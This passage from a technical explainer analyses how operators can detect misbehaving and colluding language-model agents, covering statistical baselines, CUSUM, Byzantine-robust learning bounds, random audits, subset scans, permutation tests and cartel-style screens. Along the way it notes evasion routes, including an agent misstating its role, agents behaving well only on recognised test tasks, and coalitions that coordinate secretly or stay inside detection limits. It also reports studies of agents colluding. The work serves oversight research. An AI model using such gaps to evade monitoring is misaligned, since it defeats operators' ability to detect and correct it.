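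The calibration runs must also come from agents like the ones the operator will monitor. Runs from a single agent, however many, don't capture the variation between agents. A new task, a new backbone or even a new wording of the prompt can also make the calibration runs unrepresentative, as AcMAS's false alarms on tool-using tasks showed.

Separate thresholds also give agents a reason to misstate their role. A misbehaving agent in the low-scoring role might claim to be in the high-scoring one. Its score averages 1 above the group mean, but the high-scoring role's threshold is 4.33, so the detector would catch it only about once in 2,000 episodes. The operator should therefore take an agent's role from the system that assigned the work, not from what the agent says.

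The assigned role can also be wrong. If the company puts billing and coding agents in one category called "office work", most of the spread between them returns. If it gives billing agents more access than they need, they may all use the extra access in the same way, and that use will look normal against a baseline learned from the role.

### Small shifts that last

A detector that judges each episode separately loses the evidence from earlier ones. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories, keeps a running total. If d(t) is an agent's deviation from its baseline in episode t, measured in units of the noise, then

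S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + d(t) − c)

The allowance c is usually half the shift the operator wants to catch. With c = 0.5, deviations of 1.2, 0.6 and 1.5 produce running totals of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.8. With ordinary fluctuations, the total keeps falling back towards zero, while a lasting shift makes it climb until it crosses a limit h.

With c = 0.5 and h = 5, an honest agent causes a false alarm about once every 930 episodes, and the CUSUM catches a shift of 1 after about 10 episodes on average. A single-episode threshold with the same false alarm rate would take about 52 episodes.

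With a pooled baseline, the running total makes the problem of honest differences worse because it accumulates them. At τ = 2, nearly a third of honest agents have an average at least 1 above the group's, and the CUSUM would flag a typical one of these within about 10 episodes. Using each agent's own past avoids this, but the baseline must be estimated precisely because any error in it also accumulates. With ten earlier episodes, about one agent in five has a baseline at least a quarter of a standard deviation too low. A baseline exactly a quarter too low produces a false alarm about every 140 episodes instead of every 930.

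### The same behaviour with and without permission

Even a perfect prediction of an agent's behaviour can fail to show whether the agent had permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how a company can find AI agents that employees run on its computers without approval. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote language model and runs commands on the computer, but many ordinary programs also keep a connection open and run commands.

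They define two programs as behavioural twins if they behave the same way but the software or the remote service has a different identity. A detector that relies only on behaviour must give both twins the same result. If one is an unapproved agent and the other an ordinary program, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the program.

To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote simple agents that connected to language model services and ran harmless commands. They made twins of three agents by running the same scripts with ordinary services, such as an index of Python software. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged all three twins in each of five runs. Their own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of the twins and caught all 12 test agents in most runs.

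The perfect result overstates how well the detector would do elsewhere, because the researchers had corrected the detector after seeing its errors on some of the same cases. In a separate test, it also missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary. The argument does not rule out better behavioural detectors, since real agents and ordinary programs may differ in timing or in how much data they exchange, even if a simple rule cannot distinguish them.

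Permission is harder to infer because it may not affect behaviour. Canale and Soulis observe that an unapproved agent usually does what its user asked, so the question is whether the company has authorised it. Their detector keeps a list of approved tools, and the company can authorise a tool by adding it to the list without any change in what the tool does. Similarly, if a manager had ordered the billing agent to copy the 40 contracts for an audit, the file server's log could be identical, and the monitor would need a record of the order to know that the agent was honest.

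## When can no method tell a misbehaving agent from a different one?

When honest and misbehaving agents leave identical records, as with the manager's order, neither a better baseline nor more episodes will help tell them apart.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose four billing agents, group A, open about 20 files a day, and four others, group B, open about 60. In one case, the job needs 20 files and group B is copying contracts. In another, an audit requires every agent to check 60 files, and group A is skipping the check. The monitor has only the file counts, which are the same in both cases, so they can't show which group is misbehaving.

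A detection rule bases its flags on the records, which are identical in the two worlds, so it gives the same flags in both. A rule that flags group B is right in the first world, but in the second it flags every honest agent and misses every misbehaving one. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because a rule that names group B with probability p is right with probability p in the first world and at most 1 − p in the second. It therefore can't be right more than half the time in both. In a third world, only group B has been assigned the audit and all eight agents are honest.

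Usually the two worlds produce similar records, not identical ones. Let d be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any one event. Then every rule satisfies

P₁(names B) + P₂(names A) ≤ 1 + d

because the chance of naming B can differ by at most d between the worlds. If d is 0.2, no rule can be right more than 60% of the time in both. Watching for longer increases d if each episode differs slightly between the worlds, but d stays at 0 if the episodes don't differ at all.

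The operator may still have reason to think one world is more likely. If past investigations found copying behind nine out of ten such splits, flagging group B will usually be right. But the evidence for flagging it comes from those investigations, and the file counts add nothing.

### What an honest majority adds

Now suppose the operator knows that at most three of the eight agents misbehave, and that honest agents doing this job all open about the same number of files. If five agents open 20 files and three open 60, the five must be the honest ones. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) makes the same point about machines that train a model together, where honest inputs are easy to identify if they are all equal and in the majority.

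Either assumption can fail. A majority of agents may misbehave, as in the attack on Hugging Face, or honest agents may have different jobs, so that some need 20 files and others 60. The split of five and three could then mean that three agents are copying contracts, that two of the five are skipping an audit, or that nobody is misbehaving. If honest and misbehaving agents can each open either number of files, the counts don't rule out any set of misbehaving agents. Assuming an honest majority rules out sets of four or more, which leaves 93 possible sets, including the empty set.

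A norm based on the majority can also fail when every agent is honest. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of machines hold the values −1 and +1 in nearly equal numbers. The average is close to 0, but the median is −1 or +1, whichever more machines hold. They found a similar failure when they trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on 20 honest machines with different data, in which some digits were much rarer than others. Simply averaging the machines' contributions gave 98.8% accuracy. Three methods designed to resist outliers gave between 80% and 90%, about what a model would achieve by learning only the two or three most common digits.

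### Machines that learn from different data

Research on distributed learning has produced exact limits. In this setting, n machines train one model, each using its own data. Each machine computes a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error on that machine's data would change if each parameter changed slightly. A central server combines the gradients and adjusts the model. Up to f machines may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything. The server tries to minimise the average error on the honest machines' data without knowing which machines are honest.

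The limits depend on how much honest gradients differ. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest machine i, ḡ the average honest gradient and h the number of honest machines, then (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity means that, for every setting of the model's parameters,

(1/h) × Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

At the best model for the honest machines, ḡ is 0, so G limits how much their gradients can still disagree there. B limits how fast the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point. When B is 0, G limits the spread between honest machines everywhere, so it plays much the same role as the between-agent spread τ in the earlier model.

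*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example why B is necessary. Two honest machines fit a model with a single parameter, θ. The gradient is θ on one machine's data and always 0 on the other's. The average gradient is θ/2, and the mean squared distance from it is θ²/4. This distance grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G is large enough when B is 0. But it always equals the squared average gradient, so G = 0 and B = 1 describe the two machines exactly.

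### Error that no method can remove

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound for the case where B is 0. For any training method, there are problems on which the error exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

(f/n) × G² / μ

where μ measures how steeply the error rises around its minimum. Doubling the faulty share doubles this bound, and doubling the spread between honest machines quadruples it. Further training does not reduce it.

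The proof uses two worlds. Here is a version with numbers. Ten machines each hold one value, and the server has to find the average of the honest values. Nine machines report 0 and one reports 10. If all ten are honest, the right answer is 1. If the tenth is faulty, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same reports in both worlds and gives the same answer, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. If the tenth machine reports 20 instead, the unavoidable error rises to 1. (The formula contains G² because it measures squared error.)

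At least nine of the ten machines are honest in both worlds, so an honest majority isn't enough to tell the two worlds apart. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which the server has no way to distinguish an attack it should ignore from an unusual update sent by a machine with rare and valuable data.

### The share at which protection fails

Without any limit on B, a faulty minority can do unlimited damage. Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

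f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The limit is one half when B is 0, one third when B² is 1 and one quarter when B² is 2. Below it, the error must still be at least

G²/(8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

For 100 machines, this gives the following minimum errors, as multiples of G²/(8μ):

| Faulty machines | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | No limit |
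| 40 | 2.0 | No limit |

Suppose the 100 machines fall into three groups. The data on 25 machines favour one model, the data on another 25 favour a different model, and the data on the remaining 50 barely distinguish between the two. Either the first 25 machines or the second 25 could be faulty. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, but the best model for the honest machines is different. The two models can be arbitrarily far apart, so the error has no upper bound.

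In each world, 75 machines are honest. Of these, 25 send a gradient g and 50 send almost nothing, so the average honest gradient is g/3. The mean squared distance from that average is 2g²/9, twice the squared average of g²/9, so the example is possible when B² is 2. In general, the ratio of the mean squared distance to the squared average is (n − 2f)/f. This ratio can be at most B², so the example requires f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). If B² is smaller, the gradients of the 50 machines in the middle must favor one model more strongly, which limits the damage.

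Something similar can happen with language model agents. If only 50 of 100 agents handle customer contracts, the behaviour of the other 50 provides little evidence about how an honest agent handles them. If 25 of the 50 that handle contracts misbehave, the monitor has as many misbehaving agents as honest ones to compare on this task, even though 75% of the whole group is honest.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a digit-recognition model on ten honest machines, each with images of only one digit, and added between one and nine faulty machines that sent reversed gradients. All four robust methods failed once more than a quarter of the machines were faulty. That threshold, which falls between 3 faulty machines out of 13 and 4 out of 14, is well below one half, as the theory predicts. But the methods may have failed with fewer faulty machines than the best possible method would, because Allouah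 and colleagues knew of no method that works up to the theoretical limit.

Later work accepts this limit and examines how close practical methods come to it. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) analyses a method whose error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible if f/n is below 1/(2 + 6B²). For B² = 2, that threshold is about 7%, while the theoretical limit, 1/(2 + B²), is 25%. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) also treats this limit as tight and studies how the differences between gradients change during training.

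Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate honest differences from random noise. The noise arises because machines usually compute each gradient from a small sample of their data. If every honest machine sends a running average of its recent gradients, the lasting error due to noise disappears. An error of order

κG² / (1 − κB²)

remains, and Ruan and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable for the training procedures they study. Here κ measures how strongly differences among honest machines can distort the server's combined gradient, and it is at least f/(n − 2f). The pattern matches the earlier calculations, in which averaging over episodes removed the within-agent noise σ but left the between-agent spread τ.

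The unavoidable error vanishes if G is 0, meaning that one model suits every honest machine. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the best model despite attackers, provided B and the share of faulty machines are small enough. As training proceeds, the honest gradients become more similar, which makes an attacker's interference easier to see. Models with many more parameters than they need can come close to G = 0. For agents with different jobs, the closest equivalent is a rule they all share.

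### Tolerating faulty machines and naming them

These theorems concern the quality of the final model, and a server can train a good model without identifying the faulty machines. Karimireddy and colleagues do this with bucketing. The server puts the machines into random pairs, averages each pair's gradients and applies a robust method to the averages. Pairing halves the variance between honest inputs, but a faulty machine also spoils its partner's contribution, so the share of faulty inputs can double.

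They tested bucketing on an attack in which 5 of 25 machines copied the output of one honest machine, giving too much weight to that machine's data. The attack reduced accuracy to 79% for the geometric median, a robust method that finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Bucketing raised this to 91%. It didn't identify the five attackers, whose gradients contained nothing that an honest machine wouldn't send. Plain averaging, which has no protection against outliers, reached 93%, because this attack exploits the way robust methods give too little weight to unusual machines.

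The limit of 1/(2 + B²) therefore doesn't apply to identifying the faulty machines. In the example with ten machines, the faulty share is at most 10% and the unavoidable error is small, but the server still can't tell whether the tenth machine is faulty, or whether any machine is. Language model agents normally send messages and tool calls, not gradients, so an operator can't simply measure G and B for them and work out a safe share of misbehaving agents.

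The construction of the proofs does carry over. If the same records can arise with different sets of honest agents, every method that uses only those records will sometimes accuse honest agents or miss misbehaving ones. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a related construction, in which two training problems have different solutions but produce the same combined result at the server.

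### Identifying misbehaving agents in a network

Whether a misbehaving agent can be identified depends on who can observe whom, as well as on how honest agents behave. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, studied agents that have to agree on a number, such as the speed of a group of vehicles. Each agent is supposed to repeatedly replace its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers, and it misbehaves if it departs from this rule. A single agent that keeps sending the same number can eventually bring the whole network to that number.

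In this setting, each honest agent knows the whole network and its weights, but it receives numbers only from its neighbours. Its ability to find misbehaving agents depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. To identify k misbehaving agents, the connectivity must be at least 2k + 1 if they collude and k + 1 if they don't:

| Connectivity | Colluding agents it can identify | Non-colluding agents it can identify |
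|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 |

In a network with a connectivity of four, where four agents separate an observer from the far side, everything the observer learns about that side comes through those four. By the same argument from two worlds, if two of them collude, they may be able to choose their numbers so that the observer's records are the same as if the other two were misbehaving instead. Game theory has a related condition, pairwise identifiability, which requires different players' deviations to have distinguishable effects.

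Faulty agents that don't coordinate would produce such a pattern only by an unlikely coincidence, so a lower connectivity is enough. But this lower figure doesn't guarantee that every possible error reveals its source. Pasqualetti and colleagues define agents as faulty, rather than malicious, when their behaviour is identifiable, and their theorem shows only that some identifiable behaviour exists for every set of k agents. The results hold for almost all choices of weights, and a tiny change in the weights would remove any exception.

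An observer that receives every agent's number directly can calculate what each agent should do next and compare that with what the agent does. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a single honest agent in this position can identify up to n − 1 misbehaving ones, so it doesn't need an honest majority. Honest agents can also follow different rules, such as using different weights, without being mistaken for misbehaving ones, provided the observer knows each agent's rule.

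This result assumes that an agent sends the same number to all its neighbours. Even then, an agent can start with a false number, follow the averaging rule perfectly and shift the final value without being caught, unless the observer knows which starting numbers are plausible. Operators of language model agents have a similar difficulty if they can check an agent's procedure but not the private information it started with.

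The calculations can also require a lot of computation. The number of checks grows with the number of possible sets of suspects, and there are 969 ways to choose three suspects from the 19 other agents in a group of 20. Language model agents don't follow a fixed averaging rule, so an observer can't calculate their next step exactly.

### Evidence that breaks the tie

To distinguish two worlds that produce the same records, the operator needs a new record that would differ between them. In the example with eight billing agents, the operator could give a trusted agent the same job. If that agent opens 20 files, the operator should find out why group B opened 60. If it opens 60, the operator should investigate group A. The comparison is reliable only if the reference agent is reliable and has exactly the same task. If it shares a backbone with the others, it may also share their faults.

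In distributed learning, the equivalent of a trusted agent is a set of clean data held by the server. Ruan and colleagues note that methods for giving each machine a trust score typically depend on such data, which are often unavailable. Karimireddy and colleagues point to earlier methods that overcame differences between machines when the server held all the training data. An operator of language model agents may have an advantage because it often assigned the tasks itself and can keep a record of what each agent was supposed to do.

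The operator can also mix in tasks with known answers. For example, it might put ten deliberate errors into the files and see which agents report them. An agent that skipped the audit would miss them, even if its file count looked normal. But an agent that can recognise the tests may do the work properly only on them.

Outcome checks use the results of real work in the same way. If group B is copying contracts, the copies must exist somewhere, and if group A is skipping the audit, some files will remain unchecked. Such a check can't help if both worlds end in the same state. They do in the case of the manager's order, so the operator would have to ask the manager.

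Investigations like this are too slow to carry out for every episode, but the operator can choose episodes at random. If it audits a share a of episodes, and each audit recognises misbehaviour with probability c, the chance of catching an agent that misbehaves in m episodes is

1 − (1 − ac)^m

assuming that the audits succeed or fail independently. With 5% of episodes audited and c = 0.8, the chance is 4% after one bad episode, 56% after 20 and 95% after 75. The between-agent spread τ doesn't appear in the formula, so persistent misbehaviour is equally likely to come to light however much honest agents differ. Random audits are a poor defence against a single harmful act, for which the operator needs to prevent the action or check it before it takes effect.

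Random audits also cover agents whose misbehaviour looks ordinary, unlike audits of only the highest anomaly scores, and they provide an estimate of how common misbehaviour is. If accurate audits of 100 randomly chosen episodes find no misbehaviour, the share of episodes with misbehaviour is probably below about 3%. The operator can then use the audited episodes as the trusted honest runs it needs to set its detector's threshold.

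## How can colluding agents be found when each looks normal alone?

Random audits catch an agent when one of its episodes is wrong by itself, but colluding agents may never produce such an episode. Suppose two purchasing agents each choose every day between two equally good suppliers, East and West. Independent agents would pick the same supplier on about half the days. Colluding agents might secretly agree on a supplier each morning, so that they always match:

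| | Independent | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick East | 25% | 50% |
| Both pick West | 25% | 50% |
| They differ | 50% | 0% |
| First agent picks East | 50% | 50% |
| Second agent picks East | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows are the same in both columns, so a monitor that reads only one agent's record can only guess, however long it watches. It could detect the collusion within a few weeks by reading both records together, because independent agents would match on 20 days in a row only about one time in a million. For the same reason, misconduct split among several agents is harder to detect for any monitor that watches each one alone.

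Matching choices still don't prove collusion. If East cuts its prices on some days, two honest agents will both pick East on those days without communicating.

### Scanning groups for high scores

The simplest group method keeps the individual anomaly scores and looks for a set of agents that score high together. For a group C, it calculates

S(C) = (mean score of C − mean score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

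where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. The denominator makes groups of different sizes comparable, since a large group's average is less noisy than a small one's. The detector finds the group with the highest S. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, apply this formula to scores from activation probes, but it works with any score. Such searches are called subset scans, and *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) lists earlier uses in disease surveillance, clinical trials and the search for bias in classifiers.

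Suppose six agents score 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 1.6, 1.4 and −0.3. The best group of each size is:

| Group | Mean inside | Mean outside | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| 1.6, 1.4 | 1.50 | −0.03 | 1.76 |
| 1.6, 1.4, 0.2 | 1.07 | −0.10 | 1.43 |
| 1.6, 1.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.20 | 1.18 |
| All but −0.3 | 0.64 | −0.30 | 0.86 |

The pair scores highest, so the detector identifies those two agents without being told how many colluded. Six agents form 62 possible groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all six, but the detector needs to check only the five in the table. Swapping any member for a higher-scoring outsider raises the mean inside the group and lowers the mean outside, so the best group of a given size always consists of the top scorers. The statistician Daniel Neill showed in 2012 that many other scoring formulas allow a similar shortcut. *Efficient Discovery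 of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) states the general condition that the best subset must consist of the top t records for some t.

Some group always has the highest score, even when every agent is honest. If the scores of six honest agents vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the highest S averages more than 1.7, so 1.76 would not be unusual. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* (2018) sets the threshold by simulation. It repeatedly generates data from a model of normal behaviour, runs the full scan on each simulated dataset and records the highest score. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is the value that only 1% of these highest scores exceed.

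This search over groups is costly in large fleets. Suppose 10 of 100 agents collude and each raises its score by 1.5, with within-agent noise of 1 and otherwise identical agents. The S of the true coalition averages 4.5. If the monitor accepts a 1% chance of any false alarm in the whole fleet, its chance of detecting the coalition depends on how many groups it has to consider:

| What the monitor tests | Threshold | Chance of detection |
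|---|---|---|
| The highest single score | 3.72 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 candidate groups, including the right one | 4.26 | 0.59 |
| The right group, chosen in advance | 2.33 | 0.98 |

If the monitor scans every possible group instead, the highest-scoring group among 100 honest agents will have an S of about 8 by chance, because the upper half of any set of scores lies well above the lower half. That group would usually contain about half the fleet. An operator therefore benefits a lot from first listing plausible coalitions, such as agents that share a private channel or a folder. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning* narrows its search in a similar way, by assuming that anomalous points lie near one another. Neill's scan ignores who is connected to whom, as *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) points out, and can return a group with no links between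 its parts. A scan that required links would miss agents that collude without communicating.

Honest differences between agents affect a scan as much as they affect individual scores. With the between-agent spread of 2 from the earlier examples, the chance of detecting the right group falls from 0.98 to 0.38, even when that group is chosen in advance. The problem is worse if honest agents in the same group differ from the fleet in the same direction. In the example with six agents, the scores of 1.6 and 1.4 might belong to two honest agents that share an unusual role, and the scan would flag them anyway, so a conditional baseline must be subtracted from the scores before the scan starts. If that role normally scores 1.5, the subtraction leaves 0.1 and −0.1, and the highest S drops from 1.76 to 0.37.

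S(C) also can't detect a coalition that includes every agent, because there are no honest agents to compare against. A related scan, which Mohsin and Rahman also use, compares each agent's score with a fixed model of honest and colluding scores, then adds up the evidence from all agents that look more like colluders. It can signal collusion even when every score is high, but an error in the model of honest scores makes every agent look more suspicious.

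### Agents that act alike

A scan adds up suspicion about individuals, so it would miss the two purchasing agents, whose individual scores are normal. Researchers who study social media look instead for accounts that behave alike. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) link accounts that share behavioural traces, such as the same images, hashtag sequences, retweets or timing, and then look for clusters in the resulting network. They found coordinated groups of Twitter accounts in five case studies, including ones on US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation.

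For language model agents, the traces could be files opened, queries sent or suppliers chosen. Rare traces should count for more than common ones. If 90% of agents open the staff handbook, two honest agents acting independently will both open it 81% of the time. If only 1% open a particular contract, they will both open it 0.01% of the time. A common weighting gives each shared trace the value ln(1/p), where p is the fraction of agents that have it. This is about 0.1 for the handbook and 4.6 for the contract.

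*CatchSync* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2014) uses a different measure of synchrony, designed for networks in which some accounts sell their "follows" to customers. For each user, it calculates how similar the accounts they follow are to one another, and how similar those accounts are to accounts in general. A paid follower tends to follow many accounts that closely resemble one another but few other accounts, so the first similarity is higher than expected given the second. An honest specialist could have the same pattern. For example, a coding agent would if it opened hundreds of similar source files in a company where most agents read invoices.

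Honest accounts can also join a coordinated campaign without knowing it. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that sincere activists may spread material from state-run operations. Likewise, an honest research agent might pass on a planted document because it looks relevant. The operator can use a network of shared traces to identify the agents that spread the document, but would have to find out separately which of them knew of the plan.

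### Comparing the records with shuffled ones

A permutation test estimates how much agreement chance alone would produce. For the two purchasing agents, the monitor counts the days on which they match, then randomly reorders the second agent's choices and counts again. After K reorderings, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of reorderings with at least as many matches) / (K + 1)

Whether the test is fair depends on which days the monitor shuffles together. Suppose East has a sale on 50 of 100 days. Each honest agent picks East on 90% of sale days and 10% of other days, so the two match on about 82 days. Shuffling across all 100 days produces only about 50 matches, with a standard deviation of 5, so the test would wrongly flag both agents. If the monitor instead shuffles sale days only among sale days and other days only among other days, it gets about 82 matches, and the agents' actual matches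 no longer look suspicious.

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how easily such a test can go wrong on real records. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki as a message board. Murtuza took pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours, counted the pairs with two different authors, and compared that count with the counts after randomly reassigning authors. The first p-value, 0.0005, looked like strong evidence of coordination.

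The program had thrown out every pair with a single author before the test, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs had different authors, and no shuffle could match that. The p-value of 0.0005 was the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce. In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%) had different authors, significantly fewer than in the shuffled records. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on.

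The agents may have been coordinating despite the corrected result. About 32% of all revisions contained language that agents used to relay information to one another, and Murtuza says the permutation test has limited power to detect moderate coordination. A monitor that had only the edit times would have missed the evidence in the messages.

A few pages that nearly every visiting agent edited, including the front page, also distorted the count. Adding eight of these pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Two agents that edit the front page on the same day may have nothing else in common. Murtuza therefore leaves those pages out of the permutation test but keeps them in analyses that they don't distort, since much of the conflict between the agents and the site's moderator took place on the front page.

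An operator that can repeat the same task many times can look for dependence across runs. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes estimating the mutual information between what an agent does and an outcome such as who wins a contract. Mutual information is 0 when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If two purchasing agents each pick East half the time, the mutual information between their choices is 0.19 bits if they match on 75% of days and 1 bit if they always match.

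The same proposal includes a test that shuffles the agents' identities, on the assumption that honest agents are interchangeable with respect to the outcome. Agents with different roles aren't interchangeable, so an operator should shuffle identities only among agents with the same role. Ghanem sets the threshold from control runs without collusion, for a false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%. The published results are only placeholders, so the test's detection power is unknown.

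In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), language model agents played Liar's Bar, a bluffing game where players can challenge each other's claims. The researchers compared 19 games played before some agents received a secret tool for colluding with 31 games played afterwards. The colluders almost stopped challenging, while their bluffing changed much less. With a secret communication channel, the effect size for bluffing was 0.20, meaning a randomly chosen later game had a higher bluffing rate than a randomly chosen earlier one 60% of the time, counting ties as half. With a tool that gave secret hints, the change in bluffing was not statistically significant.

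A monitor that looked only for more lying would have missed most of this change. But a cautious honest player also rarely challenges, so a better test would compare how often an agent challenges its suspected partner with how often it challenges everyone else. The p-values may also be unreliable, because the comparison treats games from the same series as independent.

### Cartel screens and honest cost differences

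Economists have long had to separate collusion from honest differences, because competing firms have different costs. The simplest screens look for prices that vary too little. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2006) studied prices before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. When it collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by more than 200%.

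The same idea works for the bids on a single contract. Suppose four independent firms bid 92, 100, 108 and 116 thousand dollars. The standard deviation of their bids is 10% of the mean. Members of a cartel might agree that one firm will bid 110 and the others 113, 114 and 115, which lowers that figure to 2%. But honest firms with nearly equal costs also bid close together, and cartel members with very different costs may bid far apart. This screen could easily flag honest agents that share a backbone and receive the same information.

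Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators use such screens to flag cases for in-depth investigation. The screens combine machine learning with measures such as the spread of bids and the rotation of winners. Idowu and colleagues also cite screens of subgroups of bidders, which remain useful when only some of the bidders collude. When all bids are screened together, the honest ones can restore enough variation to hide the cartel.

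Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, address honest differences more directly. They studied bids for highway repair contracts in the American Midwest, where a firm's costs depend on things such as its distance from the site and how much other work it has. If firms compete, their bids should satisfy two conditions once the analyst has accounted for these costs:

- The bids are independent. Knowing that one firm bid higher than its costs would predict doesn't help to predict whether another did.
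- The firms are exchangeable. If two firms swapped all their cost conditions, their bids would swap too.

To test the first condition, the analyst predicts each firm's bid from its costs and checks whether the prediction errors of two firms move together. Here are invented errors for three firms, in thousands of dollars:

| Contract | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +5 | −2 |
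| 2 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| 3 | +3 | +2 | +4 |
| 4 | −5 | −4 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | −4 |

The correlation between the firms' errors is 0.97 for A and B, −0.17 for A and C, and −0.29 for B and C. No error is large enough to stand out alone, and firm B might be much more expensive than firm A on every contract without affecting the correlation. A and B are suspicious because their bids are high on the same contracts and low on the same contracts, and their costs don't explain why.

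The clearest way to handle honest differences between agents is to predict each agent's behaviour from its own role, task, backbone and past, and then correlate the prediction errors across agents. The between-agent spread τ drops out, as it does when an agent is compared with its own past. An operator can therefore test a coding agent against a billing agent even if both look normal, because the test compares only the variation that the predictions don't explain.

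The second condition is harder to carry over because two honest agents on different backbones may respond differently to the same task, which would violate exchangeability. The operator can therefore apply that test only to agents that should behave alike, such as two instances of the same billing agent.

The independence test needs many shared episodes. For a correlation r over T episodes, a standard approximation, which ignores the uncertainty in the predictions, is

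z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(T − 3)

A correlation of 0.5 over 30 episodes gives z = 2.9, which is convincing for one pair chosen in advance. But 20 agents form 190 pairs. To limit the chance of any false alarm among them to 1%, the operator can flag only pairs with z above about 4 or below about −4. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 even half the time then takes about 57 shared episodes. An operator who can accept some wrong flags could use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict.

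The tests can also fail in ways that more data won't fix. If all the firms know that a quarry has closed and the analyst doesn't, honest bids will rise together and may look like collusion. Colluding firms that take turns bidding may appear together in too few auctions for their bids to be compared. If every firm belongs to the cartel and follows the same rule, exchangeability can hold, and a cartel that knows the tests may choose bids that satisfy both conditions. The analyst may also have to estimate the link between costs and bids from data that already include collusion, which can make some collusion look normal.

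### Honest agents that make the same mistakes

A shared backbone has the same effect as a cost that the analyst can't observe. Agents running on the same language model tend to find the same tasks difficult, so they fail together without communicating. Suppose each of two agents errs on 10% of tasks. If their errors were independent, both would err on about 10 tasks in 1,000. But suppose 10% of tasks are hard for their backbone, and each agent has a 70% chance of error on those and 3.3% on the rest. Each agent still errs on 10% of tasks, but both err on about 50 in 1,000, five times as many. The result of an independence test would then look like strong evidence of collusion, even though both agents are honest.

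Using different underlying models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. In one dataset, when two models both gave a wrong answer, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same provider or with the same architecture, but also between larger and more accurate models from different providers.

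The operator has to compare a suspicious pair with honest pairs that use the same underlying models and do the same tasks. For example, the operator can run fresh copies of the agents that cannot communicate and measure how often they make the same errors. If the copies share 50 errors in 1,000 tasks, 50 shared errors by the suspects are no evidence of collusion, but 90 would need another explanation. The copies must receive the same instructions and documents as the suspects, because two agents that read the same misleading report may repeat the same falsehood without colluding.

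This correction can also hide some real collusion. Suppose two pricing agents built on the same model each work out that high prices are profitable if the other charges them too. Isolated copies may reach the same conclusion, so the comparison would treat the agents' high prices as normal. The comparison can show whether two agents coordinate more than their shared model would explain, but the operator has to look at the result to judge whether their shared behaviour is acceptable.

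### Measuring what a coalition does to the group

*Colosseum* (Nakamura and colleagues) measures collusion by its results. In one of its environments, each agent acts for a software engineer with particular skills and limited time. The agents discuss who should do what, then each claims one task or none. The group earns points for completing tasks, with more for important ones, and loses points for unsuitable assignments and for two agents claiming the same task. Because the score follows an explicit formula, the researchers can calculate what the group would have scored if some agents had chosen differently.

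Checking whether this score falls below its normal level can miss a coalition that benefits its own members without reducing the total. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies could gain an advantage while the group performed about as well as it did with no coalition.

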